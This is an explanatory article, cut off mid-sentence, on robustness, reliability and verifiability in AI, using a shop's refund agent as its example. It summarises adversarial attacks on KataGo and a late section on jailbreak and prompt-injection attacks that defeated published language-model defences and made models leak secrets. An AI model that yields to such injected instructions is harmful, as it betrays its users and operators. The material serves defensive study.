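# Robustness, reliability and verifiability as separate requirements for advanced AI systems

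## What do robustness, reliability and verifiability mean?

Robustness, reliability and verifiability are three properties that people require of AI systems that act on a goal someone gave them. A reliable system consistently meets its requirements under the conditions it was built for. A robust system still meets them when those conditions change. A verifiable system lets other people confirm, by formal proof or testing, that it does what its makers claim. Software and safety engineers used these words long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Standards bodies, AI researchers and the European Union have since adopted them, with meanings that overlap and sometimes conflict.

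All three properties depend on a requirement, which is a stated condition that the system's behaviour must meet. A requirement written in a formal language is a formal specification. The requirement is distinct from the intended goal, which is what the people responsible for the system want it to achieve. They may have written down only part of that goal.

One example is a software agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A language model reads the customer's message, looks up the order in the shop's database, compares it with the refund policy, then calls the payment tool or sends a refusal. The policy entitles customers to a refund if they return the item unused within 30 days of delivery. The agent is required to refund every customer who meets these conditions and no one else. It fails if it refunds a worn coat or refuses to refund an unworn one returned on time.

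The agent's reliability is the rate at which it decides refund requests correctly under ordinary conditions, when the database responds and most customers describe their purchases honestly. Its robustness is how well it keeps deciding correctly when conditions change, for example when the payment tool starts timing out, a programmer renames the field that holds the delivery date, or a fraudster finds wording that gets worn coats refunded. Its verifiability is how feasible it is to produce evidence about its behavior at a cost the shop can afford. The shop's insurer might ask for evidence of the agent's error rate, or for a guarantee that no refund ever exceeds the price of the order.

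### The standard definitions

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification. Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness, which the chapter also calls generalizability, is a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definitions differ mainly in whether conditions are fixed, as for reliability, or varied, as for robustness.

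NIST adds to the borrowed wording that a robust system should also keep potential harm to people small in unexpected settings. A refund agent that stops and calls a human colleague when the database goes down meets this requirement, even though it issues no refunds. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

The framework does not define verifiability or list it among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The closest it comes to the idea is a remark, under transparency, that people have difficulty determining whether an opaque system has the other characteristics.

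The IEEE's 1990 glossary of software engineering terms defines reliability in almost the same words, but it defines robustness somewhat differently, as the degree to which a system functions correctly when it meets invalid inputs or stressful surroundings. Correct functioning is an absolute standard, whereas "maintaining a level of performance" is relative to the previous level. The IEEE definition is also hard to apply to language models. An order form can reject a negative quantity as invalid, but a customer's message can be any text, and nobody has defined which messages are valid.

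In their 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing, Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr start with dependability, which is roughly the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They define reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. The word "justifiably" adds something close to verifiability, since it requires people to have grounds for trusting the system as well as the system to behave correctly.

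### One notation for all three

Let $D$ stand for a set of conditions: which requests arrive and in what proportions, what state the database is in, how the tools behave. Formally $D$ is a probability distribution over situations. Let

$$r(D) = \Pr(\text{the system meets its requirement under conditions } D).$$

The probability also covers the agent's own randomness, because a language model can give different answers to the same message on two occasions. (Whether it gives the same result each time is its consistency.)

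$D_0$ denotes the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, tools, users and surroundings for which the shop claims the agent works. Reliability per run is $r(D_0)$, and the failure rate is $1 - r(D_0)$. The ISO/IEC definition is stricter because it refers to a time interval without failure. If errors on different requests are independent, an agent with $r(D_0) = 0.99$ has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 requests without an error, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

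The proportions inside $D$ matter as much as the kinds of request. Suppose the agent decides 99.5% of plain requests correctly and 90% of disputed ones. With 5% disputed requests, $r$ is about 0.99. After Christmas the disputed share rises to 30% and $r$ drops below 0.97, although the agent has not changed and no new kind of request has appeared. This is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) on measuring the robustness of neural networks counts a similar case as a robustness concern, in which a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women may perform differently once 80% of the speakers are men.

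For robustness, let $U$ be a set of changed conditions. There are two natural measures, the floor and the fall:

$$\min_{D \in U} r(D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(D_0) - \min_{D \in U} r(D).$$

The fall in $r$ and the worst-case $r$ can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, agent A might have $r = 0.99$ on ordinary days and 0.95 in its worst changed conditions, while agent B has 0.70 and 0.69. B has the smaller fall, but A is better under every condition. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a relative measure of this type, which divides accuracy under a perturbation by baseline accuracy and caps the result at 1. On these invented figures, B scores 0.99 and A scores 0.96. They deliberately chose measures that do not simply repeat how capable the agent is, so their robustness score needs to be reported with the accuracy figure.

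They also average over three kinds of perturbation (failing tools, a rearranged environment, rephrased instructions), whereas the formulas above use the worst case. An agent that keeps all its accuracy under two of them but only 40% under the third gets an average of 0.8.

A robustness figure can be interpreted only alongside its $U$, the list of changed conditions. If the fraudster's wording were added to that list, agent A's score might fall from 0.95 to 0.60. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a robustness claim must name the system, the behaviour, the criterion for accepting that behaviour and the test conditions. Evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a test with misspelt messages does not show how the agent copes with a renamed database field.

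Verifiability concerns two kinds of claim about $r$. One is a bound, such as "$r(D_0)$ is at least 0.99", which testers can support with a stated degree of confidence. The other is that the requirement holds in every situation that satisfies certain assumptions. If someone can prove this, then $r(D) = 1$ for every $D$ that stays within the assumptions, however often each situation occurs. Verification means producing evidence for either kind of claim, and verifiability is the extent to which people can do this with feasible effort.

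Verifiability therefore depends on both the system and the requirement. To meet the insurer's guarantee that no refund exceeds the price of the order, the shop can put a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the payment tool. A programmer can check those lines against every possible amount without looking at the language model. The requirement that the agent refund every entitled customer and no one else cannot be checked this way, because it depends on whether a coat is "unused", and nobody has a formal definition of that.

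Verifiability also depends on who is checking. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system and read its outputs, those who can also inspect the model's internal weights and computations, and those who get the code, documentation and test records around it. The insurer with only query access may be unable to establish something that the shop's own engineers know. Evidence can also become outdated. If the model's supplier releases a new version in March, the February tests were run on a system that the shop no longer uses.

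### The form of a verification theorem

In general, a proof about an agent establishes that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$ (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). In the shop, $\phi$ might include "the database records the true delivery date" and "the payment tool pays the amount that the agent enters", and $\psi$ might be "the agent pays no refund more than 30 days after delivery".

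An agent can still do harm even with such a theorem. The assumptions may be false. For example, if a courier company reports deliveries a week late, the agent may pay refunds after 37 days, which violates $\psi$. Or the agent may satisfy $\psi$ and still behave in ways that nobody wants.

Russell and colleagues divide that last possibility into two cases. Sometimes $\psi$ is wrong, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to collect as much dirt as possible and so keeps dumping its dirt and collecting it again. In other cases $\psi$ would have been harmless if $\phi$ had held. Suppose $\psi$ is "refund every order that has a return scan", and $\phi$ is the assumption that each scan corresponds to a parcel in the warehouse. If a faulty scanner registers parcels that never arrived, the agent refunds those orders too, which satisfies $\psi$ but loses the shop money. Either repairing the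 scanner or writing a better requirement would fix the problem.

The assumptions matter more for AI than for most software. Engineers define a traditional program's correctness relative to a fixed machine whose workings they know, whereas an AI system acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part. Russell and colleagues mention one way around this, which is to prove that the agent acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The theorem would then cover "orders whose record shows a delivery within 30 days", which is much easier to state and to prove. But it would no longer cover orders with wrong records, and the shop could still lose money on those.

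This is why engineers distinguish verification from validation, which checks whether the requirement is the right one for the intended use. The article calls validation "validity" and sums up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" The standard definition of validation, which NIST takes from ISO 9000, is confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. This can look like a definition of verification, but the shop's written policy may not contain those requirements.

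Nobody can prove that satisfying $\psi$ leads to desirable behaviour, because the proof would need a second formal statement defining "desirable", and there is none. If the shop's manager wrote one, somebody would have to ask whether it was right. So validation ends with people looking at what the agent does, or would do, and judging whether they want it. Russell and colleagues report a common observation in software verification, that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

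### Is robustness a part of reliability?

The sources disagree about how these properties fit together.

| Source | Where robustness belongs |
|---|---|
| Avizienis and colleagues (2004) | Under dependability, as a secondary attribute concerned with outside faults |
| NIST | Under the heading "Valid and Reliable", with adversarial use mostly under "Secure and Resilient" |
| ISO/IEC 25059, according to ISO/IEC | A sub-characteristic of reliability |
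| Rabanser and colleagues | One of four parts of reliability, without adversarial attacks |
| Russell and colleagues | The umbrella term, with verification, validity, security and control as areas of research under it |

The case for treating robustness as part of reliability comes from engineering practice. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, surveyed aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. They identified four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety, in the narrow sense of a limit on how bad the failures are. An aircraft system that works well in good weather but fails whenever a sensor ices up does not seem reliable.

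That argument is sound within limits, but much of it is about how widely to draw $D_0$. If tool timeouts happen every week, they belong in the shop's operating conditions, and $r(D_0)$ already counts the failures they cause. The same boundary matters in ISO/IEC's draft standard, which distinguishes robustness to rare conditions inside a system's intended domain, such as background noise for a German speech recogniser, from robustness to inputs outside it, such as Austrian German. Background noise is an ordinary part of speech recognition, so its effect counts towards reliability as well.

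Even so, the single number loses information that the shop needs. Suppose one order in a thousand is a gift, with different names for buyer and recipient, and the agent gets every one of these wrong. Reliability weights situations by how often they occur, so the error lowers $r(D_0)$ by only 0.001. Robustness is measured on gift orders alone, where $r = 0$. A merged score would also let a strength in one property hide a weakness in another. The overall reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so an agent that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 ties with one that scores 0.80 on each. They advise users to look at the separate measures, and they keep safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

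Attackers are the clearest reason to separate robustness from reliability. Reliability is measured over a distribution, but fraudsters don't use a given trick with a fixed frequency. They try wordings until one works, then use that one repeatedly. Minimum performance over a set $U$, rather than an average, is therefore the relevant measure here. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as part of reliability, perhaps because they consider only natural variation and accidental faults.

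The literature also uses "reliable" in two conflicting senses that the table does not show. Under the definitions of NIST and the older standards, an agent that fails often is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability to be independent of success, so an agent that wrongly refuses the same customer ten times out of ten gets the maximum score for outcome consistency, while one that is right five times out of ten gets zero. This measure is useful because a shop can plan around a predictable failure, but it is different from $r(D_0)$. A reader who moves between these literatures should check which sense an author means.

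Verifiability differs more from the other two, because it concerns what outsiders can establish about a system rather than how the system behaves. Two refund agents could have the same $r(D)$ under all conditions, yet outsiders could establish far more about one that runs on a frozen model with open records than about one that runs on a remote service that changes without notice.

### What European law asks for

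Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, makes some of these properties a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are two ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs.

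Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity: tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The law therefore divides the single set $U$ in the notation above between two headings. The article does not use the word "reliability" and instead covers the concept under accuracy and consistent performance. The counterpart to verifiability is in Article 11, which requires the technical documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it.

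Article 15 sets no minimum for $r$ and does not list the changed conditions. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The vagueness could be expensive for providers, since a breach risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

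The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses, and a refund agent resembles none of these.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of high-risk systems more time to meet the AI Act's requirements. It moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices. The recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

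The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15. It copied into the AI Act a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It also gave the Commission a new power to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

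## What does it take to keep working when conditions change?

A shop that wants its refund agent to survive change first has to know what kind of change it faces. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the agent decides a request of type $x$ correctly, and $D(x)$ the share of requests of that type. Then

$$r(D) = \sum_x D(x)\,c(x).$$

A change in conditions can alter the shares, alter which decisions count as correct, or bring in requests that nobody has tested.

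The rise in disputed requests after Christmas changes only the share of each kind of request. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The shop can calculate the new $r$ from its old test results by changing the weights in the sum, if the old tests included enough disputed requests to measure $c$ on them.

Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14. A request made on day 20 looks the same as it did last month, but the right answer has changed from a refund to a refusal. Training on more of the old data would make things worse, because every old example of a day-20 request now has the wrong answer. An agent that looks up the current policy avoids the problem, but only if someone has updated the policy text.

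New situations are harder to plan for. If the shop starts selling goods for other retailers, customers will ask to return things the shop never owned. For these requests, $c(x)$ is unknown rather than low. The agent might get confused, or it might competently keep pursuing a goal that no longer fits.

A fraudster changes conditions on purpose by repeating whatever wording works, which pushes $D$ towards the requests with the lowest $c(x)$. Owotogbe and colleagues call resistance to deliberate attacks "adversarial robustness" and resistance to natural changes, such as sensor noise or different lighting, "non-adversarial robustness".

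Average and worst-case performance need different methods. To estimate an average, testers draw requests at random and count the errors. Suppose that one honest message in a million contains a wording that gets a worn coat refunded. A random test of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including such a message, and even then the measured failure rate barely moves. To find the worst case, testers have to search for wordings that cause failures, as a fraudster does. Ordinary training also reduces the average error over the examples, so a one-in-a-million failure has almost no influence on the result.

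### Why accurate models fail after a shift

One reason learned systems fail when conditions change is that they pick up features that predict the answer only in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs. That cue is missing when a clinic uses the classifier to make the diagnosis, because no doctor has marked the lesion yet.

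Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The ink is an especially persistent one because the doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate possible model for those photographs would therefore have to use the ink, and doing so would raise its score on a test with more photographs of the same kind.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have a different cause, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Some of those models may keep working when the distribution shifts and others may not, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that do.

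Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{T}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $T$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and $S/N$ is the share of the population still susceptible. Early on, $S/N$ is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/T$ and the data reveal only that difference. Take $\beta = 0.3$ with $T = 10$, and $\beta = 0.7$ with $T = 2$. Both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic the first pair of values puts about 30% of the population in the infected group and the second pair under 5%. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value chosen for $T$ decided which forecast came out, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of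 magnitude apart.

They then looked for the same effect in deep learning by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. On the ordinary test set, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images, since every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

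The copies also disagreed more with one another on unfamiliar images. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16.0% of ordinary test images. On ObjectNet, which shows some of the same object classes in varied settings and positions, they disagreed on 50.9% of images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of those classes.

Pixelation lowered the copies' accuracy by an average of 56 points, far more than the differences between seeds. So underspecification doesn't explain most of the failure in this experiment, though changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally accurate models. The experiment does show that a buyer can't use the ordinary test to tell which copy will hold up best.

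D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation in the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the fifth, so a hospital using the fifth camera could not have chosen between them from their calibration on the other four.

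Language models showed the effect too. The team pre-trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge whether two sentences mean similar things. The 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but they differed widely in how strongly they linked professions to gender. The correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

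These results are old by the field's standards. BERT had 340 million parameters, and the effects may be a different size in current systems. The underlying argument still holds, though, because a test drawn from the training distribution can't distinguish models that differ only outside it.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application needs. Testers can compare performance across subgroups, draw a test set from shifted conditions, or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents in a similar way by rephrasing their instructions. For all of these tests, somebody has to think of the relevant change beforehand, which a determined opponent tries to prevent.

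### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be robust. It was far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and it had trained entirely against an opponent trying to beat it. In idealised versions of self-play, the players provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit.

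Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a hard-coded rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

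When researchers ran the attack again on the patched version of KataGo, the new adversary got it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attack also beat the unpatched version.

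The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beat a program that beats professionals. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, the leading professional Shin Jinseo received a handicap of two stones and extra time when he played KataGo in an official match in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

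KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more serious defence would hold. They attacked later official versions of KataGo, which had received over twice as much of this training. They also built two defended programs of their own. For one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant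 points directly. If local processing caused the missed rings, the new design should have removed the weakness.

The table gives win rates for adversaries trained against each program.

| KataGo version or variant | Adversary | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no cyclic training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no cyclic training | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% (50 games) |
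| May 2023, cyclic positions in training | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with positions from both of those attacks | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
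| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it does not stop the attacks. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its games to the original attack. Against the December 2023 version, the attacker's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a research summary on the website of the research institute FAR.AI.

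In the unexpected "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary needed only 6% of the defender's training compute to find this attack. In the other attacks, the programs failed against small variations on the ring, which people barely notice. A human who understands one ring can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo seems to have learned only particular rings.

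In the nine-round defence, each defender learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's compute, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. But it almost never won at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same effect earlier and thought that, with much more adversarial training, KataGo might take too many resources to exploit.

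Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. Over nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders against them. This favours the defender, but the next attacker doesn't have to reuse an old attack.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It cut what they call the attack probability from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, all played by the original cyclic adversary. KataGo's May 2023 version also did very well against that adversary, until somebody trained the adversary further. The hybrid network may be a real improvement, but a fixed set of old games can't show how it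 would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the Go case may not carry over fully to other systems. The convolutional design has been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to evaluate a ring. A language model trained on human text doesn't share that history. But Go has fixed rules, few legal moves and an undisputed winner, and the refund agent has none of these advantages. The safest conclusion is that high average skill doesn't bring worst-case robustness with it. We would need separate evidence to tell whether language models have the same weakness.

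### Language-model defences under attack

That evidence now exists, and it suggests that the defences are weak. Developers of language models worry about two attacks in particular. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to break its designers' rules. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in the material the model reads, so that the model stops doing what its user wants. Researchers have published many defences against both, and often reported that almost no attacks got through.

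Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Against two defences that change the prompt, attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

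The original tests went wrong because they mostly reused collections of attacks that had worked on older models. A developer can block everything in such a collection without making the model much harder to attack. In the notation used above, a fixed test measures $r$ under one set of conditions, $D_{\text{test}}$, while security depends on the minimum over everything an attacker might do. If $U$ includes the test conditions, then

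$$\min_{D \in U} r(D) \;\le\; r(D_{\text{test}}).$$

A score of 99% on a fixed test means that the system's worst-case score is at most 99%, and it could be zero. A stronger attack can lower this upper bound, but no number of failed attacks can guarantee a minimum score.

The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. A shop might reasonably settle for a defence that costs a fraudster more to break than a coat is worth. They also warn against ranking the defences by their numbers, because each was tested on different benchmarks.

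A smaller experiment suggests that filtering a model's output with separate code does help. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations by an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all now have successors, were also tested with their default safety settings. All three leaked every secret they had, though Claude resisted longer.

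The filter was easier to build than most defences because its developers knew what the secrets were and could write code to look for them. The shop's limit on the size of a refund is similarly easy to enforce in code. But a few lines of code can't detect a persuasive lie about whether a coat is unworn.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

The most obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. This works best when future conditions resemble some of that data, and data from several environments can also expose a shortcut. If the lesion photographs had come from some clinics that used ink and some that didn't, ink would have been a less dependable sign of cancer. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger image model pre-trained on a bigger collection, JFT-300M. It reached 55.5% accuracy on the heavily pixelated images, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, although the two models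 also differed in size. But underspecification remained. The standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, against 0.09 on the ordinary test. More variety in the old data also doesn't help when the right answer itself changes, as with the shop's new return window.

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. In its usual mathematical form, the developer looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

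$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the right answer for input $x$, the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is, and $A(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that an attacker could substitute for $x$. The inner maximization finds the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it.

The formula requires a set $A(x)$ whose members all share the same right answer. For images, developers often allow every pixel to change by a tiny amount, and a formal proof can sometimes cover all such changes to one image. The set is much harder to define for text, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the right answer changes. Deleting two letters from "unworn" reverses the correct decision, while a fraudster can rewrite his whole message without changing what he is entitled to. In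 practice, developers train on the attacks they can generate and hope that the protection extends to others. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on this approach, and the KataGo results show how narrowly such protection can extend, even when the attacks look alike to a person.

A third approach prepares for the worst distribution in a chosen set. Specialists call it distributionally robust optimisation:

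$$\min_\theta\; \max_{D \in U}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, this is equivalent to maximizing $\min_{D \in U} r(D)$.

Suppose the shop can choose between two agents. Agent A gets 0.5% of plain requests and 10% of disputed requests wrong. Agent B gets 2% and 4% wrong. If 5% of requests are disputed, A gets about 1% of all requests wrong and B gets 2.1% wrong, so ordinary training would favour A. If $U$ contains every possible mixture of the two types, the worst mixture for either agent is all disputed requests, and the shop would choose B under the formula. B has the lower overall error rate only when disputed requests exceed 20% of the total. Below that share, choosing B means accepting more errors in exchange for protection if disputed requests become more common.

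The formula protects the shop only against the mixtures of requests in $U$. If gift orders aren't in $U$, neither agent has been prepared for them. Making $U$ enormous isn't a solution, because the developer would then be tuning the agent for conditions that will never occur. Large networks can also bring back underspecification. If a network fits every training example in every group, its loss is close to zero under any mixture of the groups, so the formula can no longer choose between models that will behave differently on new requests.

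The remaining option is for the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. One way to detect them is to train several copies of a model and check whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful signal, since the ResNet-50 copies disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test set, but they also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images. A cautious detector will therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of the shop's requests are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. Staff would have to handle 6.7% of all requests, and nearly three quarters of those would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong refund costs and how many people the shop employs.

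Detection also relies on dangerous inputs looking unusual to the system. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% while its ring was being surrounded, so a rule to call for help when uncertain would usually have triggered too late. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for inputs that fool both it and the model. A detector also has nothing unusual to find on the day the return window changes, because a customer writes in on day 20 about returning an unworn coat, just as customers did the month before.

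## How can a system be dependable run after run?

Suppose nothing changes. The shop keeps its 30-day return window, the database responds and the fraudsters stay away. The refund agent can still get a request wrong today that it got right yesterday, and the shop wants to know how often that will happen.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and evidence. If any of these is missing, nobody can check a claim like "99% reliable".

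An agent's measured reliability depends on what counts as a failure. The agent might refund the right customer the right amount without first checking the customer's identity. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the outcome is correct. They count a referral to a person as a success when the agent recognises that it lacks information. If the agent decides 90 of 100 requests correctly, refers 8 to staff and gets 2 wrong, it is 98% reliable under their definition and 90% reliable under one that counts referrals as failures. An agent that referred every request would score 100% under their definition, so the shop should also report how many requests its staff had to handle.

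Rabanser and colleagues think the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. This is a serious problem for a general assistant that browses the web, but a smaller one for the shop, which can use years of refund requests to work out its operating conditions.

A count of failures means little without a record of how much the system was used. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo reported 224 of these events and Zoox 58. But Waymo drove much further, and Pan and colleagues calculate that Zoox had 0.593 events per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. The apparent 2% monthly decline in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from no change once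 the analysis allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts.

These events aren't crashes, and they exclude any dangerous driving that didn't lead to a takeover. Even so, the public record for AI agents is worse, because it has many incident reports but no long-running field data that pairs failures with hours of work or numbers of tool calls. Without that data, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the incidents.

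### Average success and repeated success

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. If both succeed on 90% of runs, one may be erratic, with a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other is patchy, always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing the tenth.

Researchers distinguish such agents by running each task several times. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and the runs are independent, then

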